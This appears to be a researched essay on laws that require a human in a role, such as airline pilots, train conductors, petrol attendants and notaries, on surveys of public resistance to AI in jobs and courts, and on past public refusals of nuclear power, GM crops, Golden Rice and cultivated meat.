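Most New Jersey voters support the rule. FDU Poll's *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (2026) found 64 per cent in favour, compared with 63 per cent in 2012. Support was 68 per cent among voters aged 30 or under and 61 per cent among those over 65, so there is no sign that it will fade as older voters die. The question was filler in an experiment about something else, and the pollsters advise some caution about the exact figures.

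People who would merely prefer a human attendant may want a ban on self-service, even though stations could offer both kinds of service, because a ban stops other customers from switching. New Jersey's legislators noted that full service usually costs much more where self-service is legal. If most drivers switch, the rest have to pay more for an attendant or give up having one.

### Two pilots and two-person train crews

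Aircraft makers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having both pilots at the controls, and concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. The main difficulties are detecting that a lone pilot has fallen ill or asleep, coping with the other pilot's grogginess after waking, letting pilots use the toilet, and replacing the checks that two pilots make on each other. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reported the finding in June.

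A safety rule of this kind is hard to overturn with accident statistics. Suppose airliners with two pilots have one fatal accident in every 5 million flights. To be 95 per cent confident that single-pilot flights were no more dangerous, an airline would need about 15 million of them without a fatal accident. Even if single-pilot flights were exactly as safe, the airline should expect three fatal accidents in that many flights, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. It would also need permission to fly with one pilot before it could collect any of this evidence.

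So regulators have to rely on simulators, engineering analysis and indirect evidence. EASA wants airlines to use new cockpit technology, including systems that monitor crew alertness, with two-pilot crews first, and would consider smaller crews only after that technology had proved effective. In January 2025 it moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

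ALPA and an international pilots' federation now lead the campaign to keep two pilots in the cockpit. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined them in December 2026, as its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announced, and accused manufacturers and airlines of putting cost cuts ahead of passengers' interests. ALPA's warnings about losing the flight engineer proved overstated, since flying became much safer over the following decades. But removing the engineer still left two pilots to check each other, whereas the new proposal would leave one pilot alone for hours at a time, with nobody to notice a mistake.

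Regulators can also reinstate a requirement they have relaxed. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew its authorisation for certain Cessna Citation business jets to fly with one pilot. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports that the agency cited safety and widespread breaches of the previous conditions.

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and some railways have since gone down to one. The second person is the conductor, whose remaining work includes managing the cars, talking to dispatchers and dealing with breakdowns. The argument about whether trains need a conductor grew after July 2013, when a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions killed 47 people.

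The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016 but abandoned it in 2019, because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. A court threw out that decision in 2021. In 2024 the FRA issued a rule that requires two people by default. Large railways can run one-person crews only if they show that doing so would be at least as safe, while smaller ones can often do so after notifying the agency and taking certain precautions.

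Railways and their trade associations sued, and in August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The railways argued that the FRA still had no data showing that one-person crews were more dangerous. The judges answered that an agency can act on other evidence. The FRA had cited trains nearly three miles long, tasks, such as setting a hand brake, that a second person does better, and a rise of more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human error. That rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because most trains already had two-person crews during those years.

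The lack of clear data counted against requiring a second crew member in 2019 and against removing one in 2024. This change in the burden of proof mattered more than any new machine. NTU, a taxpayers' group that supported the railways, points out in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that Congress had declined to set a minimum crew size. Administrations of both parties have nevertheless backed the rule. President Biden's FRA wrote it, and the train drivers' union BLET thanked the Trump administration for defending it in court.

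Jobs are part of this dispute too, although the FRA defended its rule only on safety grounds. The railways argued that the agency had ignored the wages they would save with smaller crews, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. The court rejected this argument, partly because the FRA might still approve one-person crews.

### Lorries, therapists and prescriptions

Newer rules are harder to classify because nobody knows yet how long they will last. Waymo opened a driverless car service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, though other states differed on whether to allow this. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in heavy self-driving vehicles, including lorries. The Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, supported the bills on grounds of safety and jobs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

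A person can remain in the cab even when no law requires it. Aurora began driverless lorry deliveries in Texas in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the lorry's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for one. Aurora said the lorry did not need the observer to drive safely.

Rules on therapy have moved the other way. In 2025 Nevada and Illinois barred AI from providing it, and Illinois set fines of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists in Illinois may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records. State officials said the law would protect patients from unqualified products and preserve therapists' jobs. They did not claim that care from a computer would insult a patient's dignity, and a good enough trial could in principle resolve their concern about quality.

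Utah relaxed its rules on prescribing in January 2026, when it began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Once doctors have reviewed the first 250 renewals in a class of drug, the software can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. A clinician still has to write the original prescription. Doctronic said it had bought malpractice insurance that covers the software. The insurance meets one practical part of the demand for accountability by giving an injured patient someone to claim against, but it does not provide a doctor who can answer for the decision.

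### A person in name only

The fireman on a diesel locomotive and the observer in Aurora's cab both show how a human presence can become a formality once most of the work has gone. Notaries, who witness signatures on documents such as property deeds, have kept their work and their authority, but in most American states they no longer have to be in the room with the signer. States traditionally required the signer to appear in person so that the notary could check the signer's identity and watch for signs of pressure. Virginia allowed notaries to do this by video from 2012. Other states followed, many of them after the pandemic made meetings difficult, and more than 40 now permit it.

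Patent law could go further and require only that a human be named as the inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for US patents on a food container and a flashing beacon, listing an AI system called DABUS as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that only a human can be an inventor, because the Patent Act describes an inventor as an "individual". The court did not decide whether inventions that people make with AI's help can be patented.

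The US patent office issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires a human to have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and complete idea of it. It replaced guidance from February 2024, which had required a significant contribution from a human.

If a chemist asks an AI model for a molecule that blocks a protein, and the model supplies one that works, then on a strict reading the chemist did not conceive the molecule and nobody can patent it. But the patent office normally presumes that the inventor named on the application is the real one. The chemist wants the patent and may be the only person who knows where the idea came from. The main risk to the chemist is that a competitor will later challenge the patent in court and obtain the chemist's exchanges with the model.

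If such challenges are rare, the human-inventor rule could last for decades while machines do most of the inventing, and it would delay almost nothing. The number of human requirements that survive is therefore a poor measure of how much they slow innovation.

### The grounds people gave

The table groups the cases by the main reason people gave for keeping a human in the role. In some cases, people disagree about whether a machine can do the work yet.

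| Main ground | Human role | Main defenders | Substitute ready | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Lift operator | Nervous passengers | About 1953 | Largely gone by the 1970s |
| Safety | Second airline pilot | Pilots' and transport unions | Not yet shown | Still required |
| Safety | Second train crew member | Rail unions, US government | Disputed | Required in 2024, upheld in 2026 |
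| Safety and jobs | Locomotive fireman | Firemen's union | 1930s | Most jobs cut from 1964, rest phased out from 1972 |
| Safety and jobs | Flight engineer | Pilots' union | Mid-1960s | Case for the role rejected in 1981 |
| Safety and jobs | Oregon petrol attendant | Legislators, a union | 1947 | Required at only half of pumps from 2023 |
| Safety and jobs | New Jersey petrol attendant | Legislators, unions, most voters | 1947 | Still required |
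| Safety and jobs | Person in a self-driving lorry | Drivers' union | Disputed | Requirement vetoed in California in 2023 and 2024 |
| Safety and jobs | Therapist | Illinois and Nevada legislators | Disputed | Required by new laws in 2025 |
| Accountability | Prescriber | State licensing law | Disputed | Partly waived in Utah in 2026 |
| Accountability | Notary in the same room | State law | By 2012 | Video now allowed in most states |
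| Accountability | Inventor | US courts and patent office | Disputed | Upheld in 2022 |
| Dignity | None of these cases | | | |

The arguments used to defend a rule did not predict whether it would survive. Oregon and New Jersey both defended their petrol rules mainly on grounds of safety and jobs, but Oregon relaxed its rule and New Jersey didn't. Whether people agreed that the substitute worked mattered more. In the five cases where it had clearly worked for decades (lifts, diesels, two-pilot jets and the two petrol rules), only New Jersey kept the requirement intact. Regulators still doubt that it is safe to fly with one pilot or run a train with one crew member, so the rules requiring a second are not clear examples of rules that have outlived their purpose.

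Even the requirements that were eventually dropped lasted a long time. Flight engineers remained for about 16 years after the first jets that did not need them, and locomotive firemen for three decades or more after they were no longer needed. Oregon's full ban on self-service petrol ended 76 years after the first self-service station opened. Amodei's forecast for medicine covers only 5 to 10 years, so delays that long would matter a great deal to it. The comparison is limited, though, because the savings from dropping a petrol attendant were far smaller than those he expects from AI.

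These cases are a biased sample. People remember lift operators because they vanished so completely, and New Jersey's attendants because they are an oddity. Many other rules lapsed without an argument and were forgotten. People also rarely think of rules so secure that nobody has challenged them, such as the one that jurors must be human. All the cases but one are also American. A better test would be to trace what happened to every provision in one state's 1950 code that required a person to do something, but nobody appears to have done this.

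### Whether any of these rules was about status

Most of these rules required a human because machines could not do the whole job. Passengers wanted a lift operator in case the lift went wrong, and EASA wants a second pilot in case the first falls ill. A machine that handled those emergencies perfectly would remove the need for either. This history is relevant to human subjects in drug trials, who are needed mainly because no substitute is good enough yet, but it is poor evidence about consent.

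Protecting jobs looks more like a matter of status, since a worker replaced by even a perfect machine still loses their wage. But employers can compensate workers in other ways. The American railways let many firemen stay until they chose to leave, after which nobody had a personal claim to the job. Drug companies cannot settle claims to consent this way, because every new patient has their own.

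The rules for notaries, prescribers and inventors come closest to a true status requirement, because each role needs legal standing that no level of skill confers. Humans have kept that standing in two of the three cases as the technology changed. In the third, Utah has begun to relax the requirement. Three cases are far too few to show how often people give up such requirements.

None of the three closely resembles consent, either. A notary or a prescriber acts for someone else, so the public can ask whether a machine would serve that person better, whereas a trial volunteer decides what may happen to their own body. The limited exceptions to research consent are more direct evidence of how firmly people hold to that right.

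The human-inventor rule suggests one way that the consent requirement could weaken without anyone repealing it. If volunteers began tapping "agree" without reading what a trial involved, as most people do with software licences, researchers would still have a signature for every participant. An ethics committee could detect this only by checking what the volunteers had understood.

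## Whether objections to AI fade as it improves

Restrepo expects patients to accept an AI therapist once it is good enough, much as passengers came to accept lifts without operators. Whether he is right depends on why people object to AI. If they object to its mistakes, their objections will fade as it makes fewer. A principled objection would remain even if AI proved safe and better than the human alternative. Susskind's moral limit consists of such objections. Several recent surveys and experiments try to separate the two kinds of objection.

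### Support for automating 940 occupations

In 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults about AI in 940 occupations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated ten occupations. Participants first said whether AI should fully automate an occupation's core tasks, given what it could do at the time. They then answered again for a hypothetical AI that did those tasks better than people and much more cheaply (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, *Morally Repugnant AI?*, 2026).

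Most participants supported automation in 30 per cent of occupations with current AI and in 58 per cent with better, cheaper AI. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance comes from doubts about performance. However, the increase doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because they counted an occupation as supported only if more than half of the participants who rated it agreed. A rise in support from 48 to 52 per cent therefore counts as much as a rise from 10 to 90.

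Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines", and the average gave a score from 1 to 7. An occupation counted as repugnant if its score was above the midpoint of 4 by more than sampling error could explain. About 12 per cent of occupations met this standard. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the highest and lowest scores:

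| Type of worker | Average score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Carers for children | 5.86 |
| Therapists for couples and families | 5.64 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

Even with better and cheaper AI, 42 per cent of occupations lacked majority support for automation. Most of these, about 30 per cent of all occupations, did not face a clear moral objection either. Some participants may have worried about jobs or doubted that AI would ever be that good.

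Whether people eventually accept automation in this middle group greatly affects how much output can rise. If 12 per cent of tasks stay human, output can rise about 21 times, but if 42 per cent do, it can rise only about 3.5 times. These figures assume that occupations stand for equally important tasks, the elasticity of substitution is 0.3 and displaced workers can move. The 12 per cent share is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's guess that people would value 5 to 10 per cent of tasks only if a human did them.

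The results for individual occupations are rough, because only about 25 people rated each one. With so few raters, a score has to be well above 4 to count as repugnant, so a larger survey might add occupations to the off-limits group.

### Opponents who say nothing would change their minds

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* approaches the question by counting people rather than occupations. It first examines American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and finds as much moral language about AI as about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, which have both met long public resistance. Headlines don't show what readers believe, so the paper also surveys representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI.

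Between 6 and 44 per cent of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents said that good consequences would not change their view, that the amount of AI use made no difference, and that it was wrong everywhere. If "most" means more than half for each use, committed opponents were 22 to 44 per cent of participants for the least popular use and 3 to 6 per cent for the most popular. Minorities of this size can refuse a product for themselves, but they would need allies to ban it for everyone, as New Jersey does with self-service petrol.

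Opponents typically gave practical reasons even when their answers suggested a moral objection, so surveys that only ask people what worries them are harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in a survey of 1,500 American workers, 45 per cent doubted that AI was accurate and reliable, while 16 per cent worried about a lack of human oversight. If AI became reliable, some of the 45 per cent might find a new reason to object.

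People may also overstate how firm their objections are. It is easy for them to tell a researcher that no benefit would change their minds when they have not had to refuse a treatment that would save their child. The psychologist Oldemburgo de Mello, who worked on the study, accepts that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable but questions whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to see things in moral terms.

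### How far better performance can go

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 589 Americans on 100 uses of AI, from drafting emails to launching nuclear weapons. Each participant rated 12 of the uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). They also said whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability.

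These five qualities predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average acceptability. Risk and benefit alone predicted 70 per cent, so people seem to care about more than results. For the 40 uses by organisations, such as employers, hospitals and courts, the researchers' equation is:

Acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

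Each quality's value in the equation is the share of participants who ticked it, from 0 to 1. Suppose 60 per cent of people think a use is risky, 50 per cent see a benefit, 10 per cent call it dishonest, 50 per cent call it unnatural, and 60 per cent think it reduces accountability. The equation gives a score of 3.3, which is on the unacceptable side of the midpoint. If better AI cuts the share who see a risk to 10 per cent and raises the share who see a benefit to 90 per cent, the score rises to 4.6 and the use becomes acceptable. But if 90 per cent rather than 50 call the use unnatural, the same improvement raises the score only from 2.3 to 3.5.

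The calculation is only a rough guide because it compares different uses at one moment and does not follow any single use as it improves. People may also tick a use's bad qualities because they already dislike it. When Eriksson and colleagues allowed for this by giving equal weight to supporters and opponents, the five qualities predicted 47 per cent of the variation.

Experience might soften some objections. Participants who had encountered a particular use of AI tended to find it more acceptable, less risky and less unnatural. This could be largely because people who like AI are more likely to try it. But the pattern also held, more weakly, for uses by organisations, where people often have no choice.

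Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested more directly how much accuracy people would trade for a human decision. In their experiment, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, they showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked which they would rather be judged by. The systems varied randomly in features including who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether applicants could appeal.

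Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the final decision. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30 to 10 per cent added 28.5 points, so they were willing to accept a machine's decision if it was accurate enough. But their preference for a human decision did not shrink as systems became more accurate. It was 24 points when the wrongful rejection rate was 30 per cent and 28.5 points when it was 10 per cent.

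This limits what better AI can achieve on its own. If a human-run system rejects only 10 per cent of good applicants, a perfect machine can remove only those errors. At the rate in the experiment, that would be worth about 14 points, half of what the human is worth. If the human-run system rejects 30 per cent, a perfect machine would gain about 43 points, more than the human is worth. The researchers tested no error rate below 10 per cent, so these estimates assume that the gain from each percentage point stays the same down to zero. They also assume that AI does not improve the human-run system.

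### Judges, officials and politicians

People seem most reluctant to let AI decide court cases. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people thought a case was less fair when an AI judge decided it, a difference the paper calls a human-AI fairness gap. Giving the parties a hearing and making the AI's decision easier to understand reduced the gap.

Giving a human the final say can eliminate the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human decisions. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 participants how fair they found decisions about prison sentences, bail and arbitration. Some of the decisions came from a person alone, some from software alone, and some from a person who had reviewed what the software recommended. On average, participants thought the reviewed decisions were as fair as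 purely human ones, even when the human barely looked at the case. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system seem legitimate.

The human reviewer closed the gap fully for white and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes an American study in which people generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. People who trust human judges less may be less reassured by having one, which could explain both results.

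People want more from a court than fairness. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* reports experiments in which the more judges and legislators used AI, the less moral authority people gave to their rulings and statutes. People might therefore accept an AI-assisted decision as fair because a human signed it, yet be less inclined to treat it as law.

In public administration, some of the resistance to AI comes from doubts about its accuracy. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, compared how fair people found decisions in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People rated fully automated decisions as the least fair, and decisions that combined a machine's predictions with close human involvement as the fairest. Beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference, and better AI could presumably change those beliefs.

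Better performance does less for citizens' sense of control than for their trust in government. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment on AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. Reading about the practical benefits of AI in routine tasks raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control over it. A faster benefits office might strengthen both effects.

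In politics, people are more open to AI as an adviser than as a ruler. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a study in which more than 60 per cent of participants would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and giving politicians the rest. But AI candidates have done badly in elections. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell after its first campaign, and in 2022 it won only 516 votes. Voters may have rejected it for other reasons, since most outsiders lose.

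Most of these experiments used American participants and imaginary cases. Answers also depend on what people have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. People who first considered whether human recruiters might discriminate worried less about discrimination by AI, while those who thought about AI first became more critical of human decision-makers. So a scandal about biased judges could raise support for AI judges without any improvement in the technology.

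### What people say and what they do

Hiring shows how far people's behaviour can differ from their stated views. About two-thirds of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Yet the share of American organisations using AI in human resources rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025, according to surveys that Wang and colleagues cite. Many of those who said they would not want to apply to such employers have probably done so since, often without knowing it.

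People can go along with AI without changing their minds about it. In the hiring experiment, 7.8 per cent of job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it. People who need work cannot easily refuse. A hiring system can therefore spread quickly without persuading job seekers that it is legitimate, whereas a new therapy app needs willing customers.

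The moralization study provides the best comparison between stated objections and later behaviour. The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days after asking for their views and gave them a task in which using AI would have helped them. A one-standard-deviation increase in moral opposition was associated with 42 per cent less use of AI.

Moral objections predicted behaviour more than a year and a half later, which suggests that they were lasting. But many people who held them still used AI when it was useful. The task was also much less serious than choosing a doctor, and the study did not test whether the same people would drop their objections as AI improved.

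Stated enthusiasm can be just as misleading. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted AI to take over tasks accounted for only 1.26 per cent of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025, according to *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). The share may be low because those occupations employ few people or need help that a chatbot could not give.

### Which human stages people object to automating

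Most people probably have no principled objection to replacing human subjects with AI. None of these surveys asked whether a computer model should replace volunteers in a drug trial, but if a model were accurate enough, few people would have a reason to insist that someone take an untested drug.

Consent is different, because a person can trust a program's prediction and still want to decide for themselves. The evidence comes from law and moral argument rather than from these surveys.

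Users' objections vary with the product. People most want to keep humans in work such as childcare, therapy, religious ministry and sport, where much of what they value is the relationship or the achievement. The jobs Americans least mind giving to AI include that of biostatisticians, who analyse trial results. These preferences give little sign that people would object on principle to a vaccine because software designed it.

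Among people with public authority, those who judge individuals are the most protected from replacement by AI. The high repugnance score for administrative law judges fits Tasioulas's argument that people should answer to a fellow human. The objection may be weaker for drug regulators, who judge products rather than people, but none of these studies tested whether it is.

Even if the public firmly insists on human judges, decisions might slow very little. If the public accepts a judge who spends five minutes confirming each AI ruling, one judge could decide 90 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. Tasioulas would say that such a judge cannot properly answer for the rulings, but participants in the court experiments thought a brief review was fair enough.

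## How long public rejection has held technologies back

Surveys record what people say about refusing AI, but few participants have had to give anything up to refuse it. Voters, courts and shoppers have refused several other working technologies, sometimes for decades. Refusal can stop researchers from developing a technology, regulators from approving it, or firms from selling it. High costs, competitors and lawsuits can do the same, so the public has not necessarily rejected a technology that fails to spread.

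### Who resists and why

Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of technology policy, studied nearly 600 years of conflicts over new technologies. In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Juma (2016) argues that economic interests often lie behind the concerns opponents usually raise about health, morals or the environment. For example, Americans who opposed margarine, which competed with dairy farmers' butter, called it "Bull Butter" and claimed it stunted growth. *Why important innovations stall* (2016), a summary of the book, lists four sources of resistance: intuitive disgust, vested interests, intellectual objections, and the psychology of choices about food and health.

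Juma expects resistance to be strongest when people think a small group will get the benefits while everyone shares the risks, or that the risks will come soon and the benefits late. Resistance also depends on who would gain or lose power. Ottoman rulers opposed printing the Koran for nearly 400 years, partly because it would have weakened religious leaders, and relented once print seemed to strengthen their own rule, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016).

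Many of Juma's best-known examples, such as coffee, tractors and refrigeration, eventually gained acceptance. They show how resistance can end, but they can't be used to estimate how often it ends.

### Nuclear power

Italy had three nuclear power stations in service when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. In a referendum in November 1987, about 80 per cent of voters backed repealing laws that made nuclear plants easier to build. The referendum didn't cover closing the existing plants, but Italy shut the last two in 1990. A later government planned new plants, but in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan on a turnout of about 55 per cent. In 2025, 38 years after the first vote, the government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back.

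Germany's exit from nuclear power is the clearest case of refusal, because cost cannot explain it. Its reactors were already running and produced about 22 per cent of its electricity in 2010. After Fukushima, parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close them all by the end of 2022, and the government later agreed to pay their owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. Russia's cuts to gas supplies delayed the last three closures only until 15 April 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59 per cent of Germans thought the closures were wrong. The policy continued after it had lost majority support, partly because the operators had spent more than a decade preparing to close.

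For new nuclear plants, cost matters at least as much as public opinion. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. France has long accepted nuclear power, yet its newest reactor, Flamanville 3, started supplying electricity in December 2024, 12 years late and at about four times its original budget. Cost and public opinion are hard to separate completely, since public fear can lead to stricter safety rules and longer court cases, which raise costs.

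Italy and Germany's rejection of nuclear power did not stop its use elsewhere. China had three working reactors in 2000 and more than 55 by 2025. Reactors worldwide produced slightly more electricity in 2024 than in 2006, the previous record year, although their share of all electricity had fallen from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 9 per cent. Germany still enriches uranium for foreign reactors, and Italy still imports French electricity, most of which is nuclear.

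Several governments have changed their policies on nuclear power since the gas crisis of 2022. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to phase it out and repealed the law in 2025. But building a reactor takes much longer than repealing a law, so a country that reverses its policy can still wait a decade or more for the electricity.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Farmers in the United States began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops resist insects or survive weedkillers, so farmers and seed companies benefited directly while shoppers noticed little difference. Juma expects this pattern to provoke resistance. Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops.

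European farmers still grow very few GM crops. Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), which quotes the US Department of Agriculture, put the area at 102,000 hectares, all of it maize in Spain and Portugal. This was about 1 per cent of the EU's maize. The EU had authorised only one variety for cultivation, and 19 member countries banned it in all or part of their territory. Farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Brazil alone had 70 million hectares, and China's area grew by 79 per cent in a year.

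Europeans' rejection of GM crops also works through rules that fall short of a ban. According to *Romania Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (2025), Romanian farmers gave up GM maize in 2015 mainly because they were required to keep it apart from other crops, certify it and trace it. These requirements cost money, and they exist largely because voters and consumers distrusted the crop. A study of farmers' accounts might therefore record the effect of public distrust as a failure on price.

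The refusal mostly covers growing the crops rather than using them. Spain is the EU's largest grower of GM maize and a major user of GM animal feed (Guerrero, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, 2025). European livestock farmers depend on imported GM feed, so Europeans who would not knowingly buy GM food often eat meat from animals raised on GM feed. Worldwide, 44 countries have grown GM crops since 1996 and another 29 have only imported them, according to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes the technology (*Global Status of Commercialized Biotech/GM Crops*, 2026).

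The EU has now relaxed its rules for some newer techniques. In July 2018 its highest court ruled that the GM rules covered plants made with new methods of gene editing, which change a plant's own genes at chosen places. Approval under those rules could take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026). The EU adopted a new law on 17 June 2026, but it applies only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Plant breeders will by then have waited ten years since the ruling for the change.

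According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), the law exempts plants from most GM rules if they have only a few changes that could have come from ordinary breeding. Plants with larger changes remain under those rules, and member countries can still ban their cultivation. The law also denies the easier route to plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide, the two traits that made GM crops a commercial success elsewhere. Organic farmers may not use any gene-edited plants. The EU has therefore accepted a newer technology that avoids some of the old objections, but has kept most of its restrictions on the older one that the public rejected.

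### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a harder case for Juma's account because poor children would benefit most from it. Its developers added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can cause blindness and leaves children more likely to die of infections. The first version dates from 1999, and *Time* put the rice on its cover in 2000.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, assumed that India could have used Golden Rice from 2002 and estimated that the country had already lost 1,424,000 years of healthy life because of the delay. That is nearly 120,000 a year over about 12 years. Scientific American's opinion article *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used the estimate to blame opponents of GM crops.

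The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover found little evidence that activists had caused the delay up to 2016, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. Breeders in the Philippines were still struggling to make Golden Rice yield as well as ordinary varieties, and had not yet applied for permission to sell it. Activists destroyed a test plot in 2013, but it was small and one of many. Early versions also contained too little beta-carotene to make much difference, a problem the developers later solved, according to *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants*.

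Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that regulation caused some of these technical delays. Regulators separately approve each "event", meaning one particular insertion of the new genes. Taking several events through the process at once would have been very expensive, so developers chose one and bred it slowly into local varieties. If it turned out badly, they had to go back and try another. Wesseler and Zilberman add that opposition was the main reason for the regulatory delay in India.

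Both accounts may be partly right, but they imply very different answers about how much harm refusal did. If the rice could not have been ready before 2016 under any rules, opponents caused none of the loss that the 2014 paper counted. But if lighter rules would have made it ready five years earlier, opponents share responsibility for up to five years of that loss.

Refusal clearly became the obstacle to Golden Rice only after the technical problems were solved. The Philippines approved the rice as food in December 2019 and for commercial growing in July 2021, the first country to do so, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed it there. Farmers had harvested about 100 tonnes when the Court of Appeals revoked the permit on 17 April 2024. Masipag, a group of farmers and scientists, had brought the case with Greenpeace, and the judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty"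 about the crop's effects. The order also halted field testing, according to Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. It was still in force in December 2025, while the Supreme Court considered an appeal, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). By then, 26 years had passed since the first version of the rice, and the court order had been in force for less than two of them.

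Organised opponents and judges rejected Golden Rice more than consumers did. In a survey of 333 Filipino adults, willingness to eat it depended most on reliable information and on expecting to find it in shops, according to ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026).

Even the opponents wanted to keep the GM imports that farmers depended on. The first ruling also blocked applications to import, test or grow any other GM product until the government improved its risk assessments. In May 2024 the petitioners asked the court to reconsider that part, because Philippine farmers feed their animals on imported GM maize and soya. The court removed it in August, according to the Inquirer's *CA*. The Philippines approved GM maize in 2002, and by early 2025 the crop covered 741,000 hectares of farmland. In April 2026 regulators approved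 a different GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, for commercial growing, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026).

### Cultivated meat and irradiated food

Companies grow cultivated meat from animal cells in tanks. Singapore approved the first product in December 2020, and in June 2023 the United States allowed two companies to sell cultivated chicken. In May 2024 Florida became the first state to ban the sale of cultivated meat, and by September 2025 seven states had passed bans or temporary bans. Florida's governor presented the ban as a defence of the state's farmers and ranchers, which fits Juma's account of vested interests unusually well.

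These bans stopped sales in some places but not research or federal approval. They also caused little of the industry's trouble so far. Investment in cultivated meat fell by roughly four-fifths between 2021 and 2023, before any state had acted, mainly because companies could not make it cheaply in large amounts. American diners had been able to buy it in only a couple of restaurants. The bans suggest that some legislators expected other people to buy cultivated meat, since a ban would be unnecessary if nobody wanted it.

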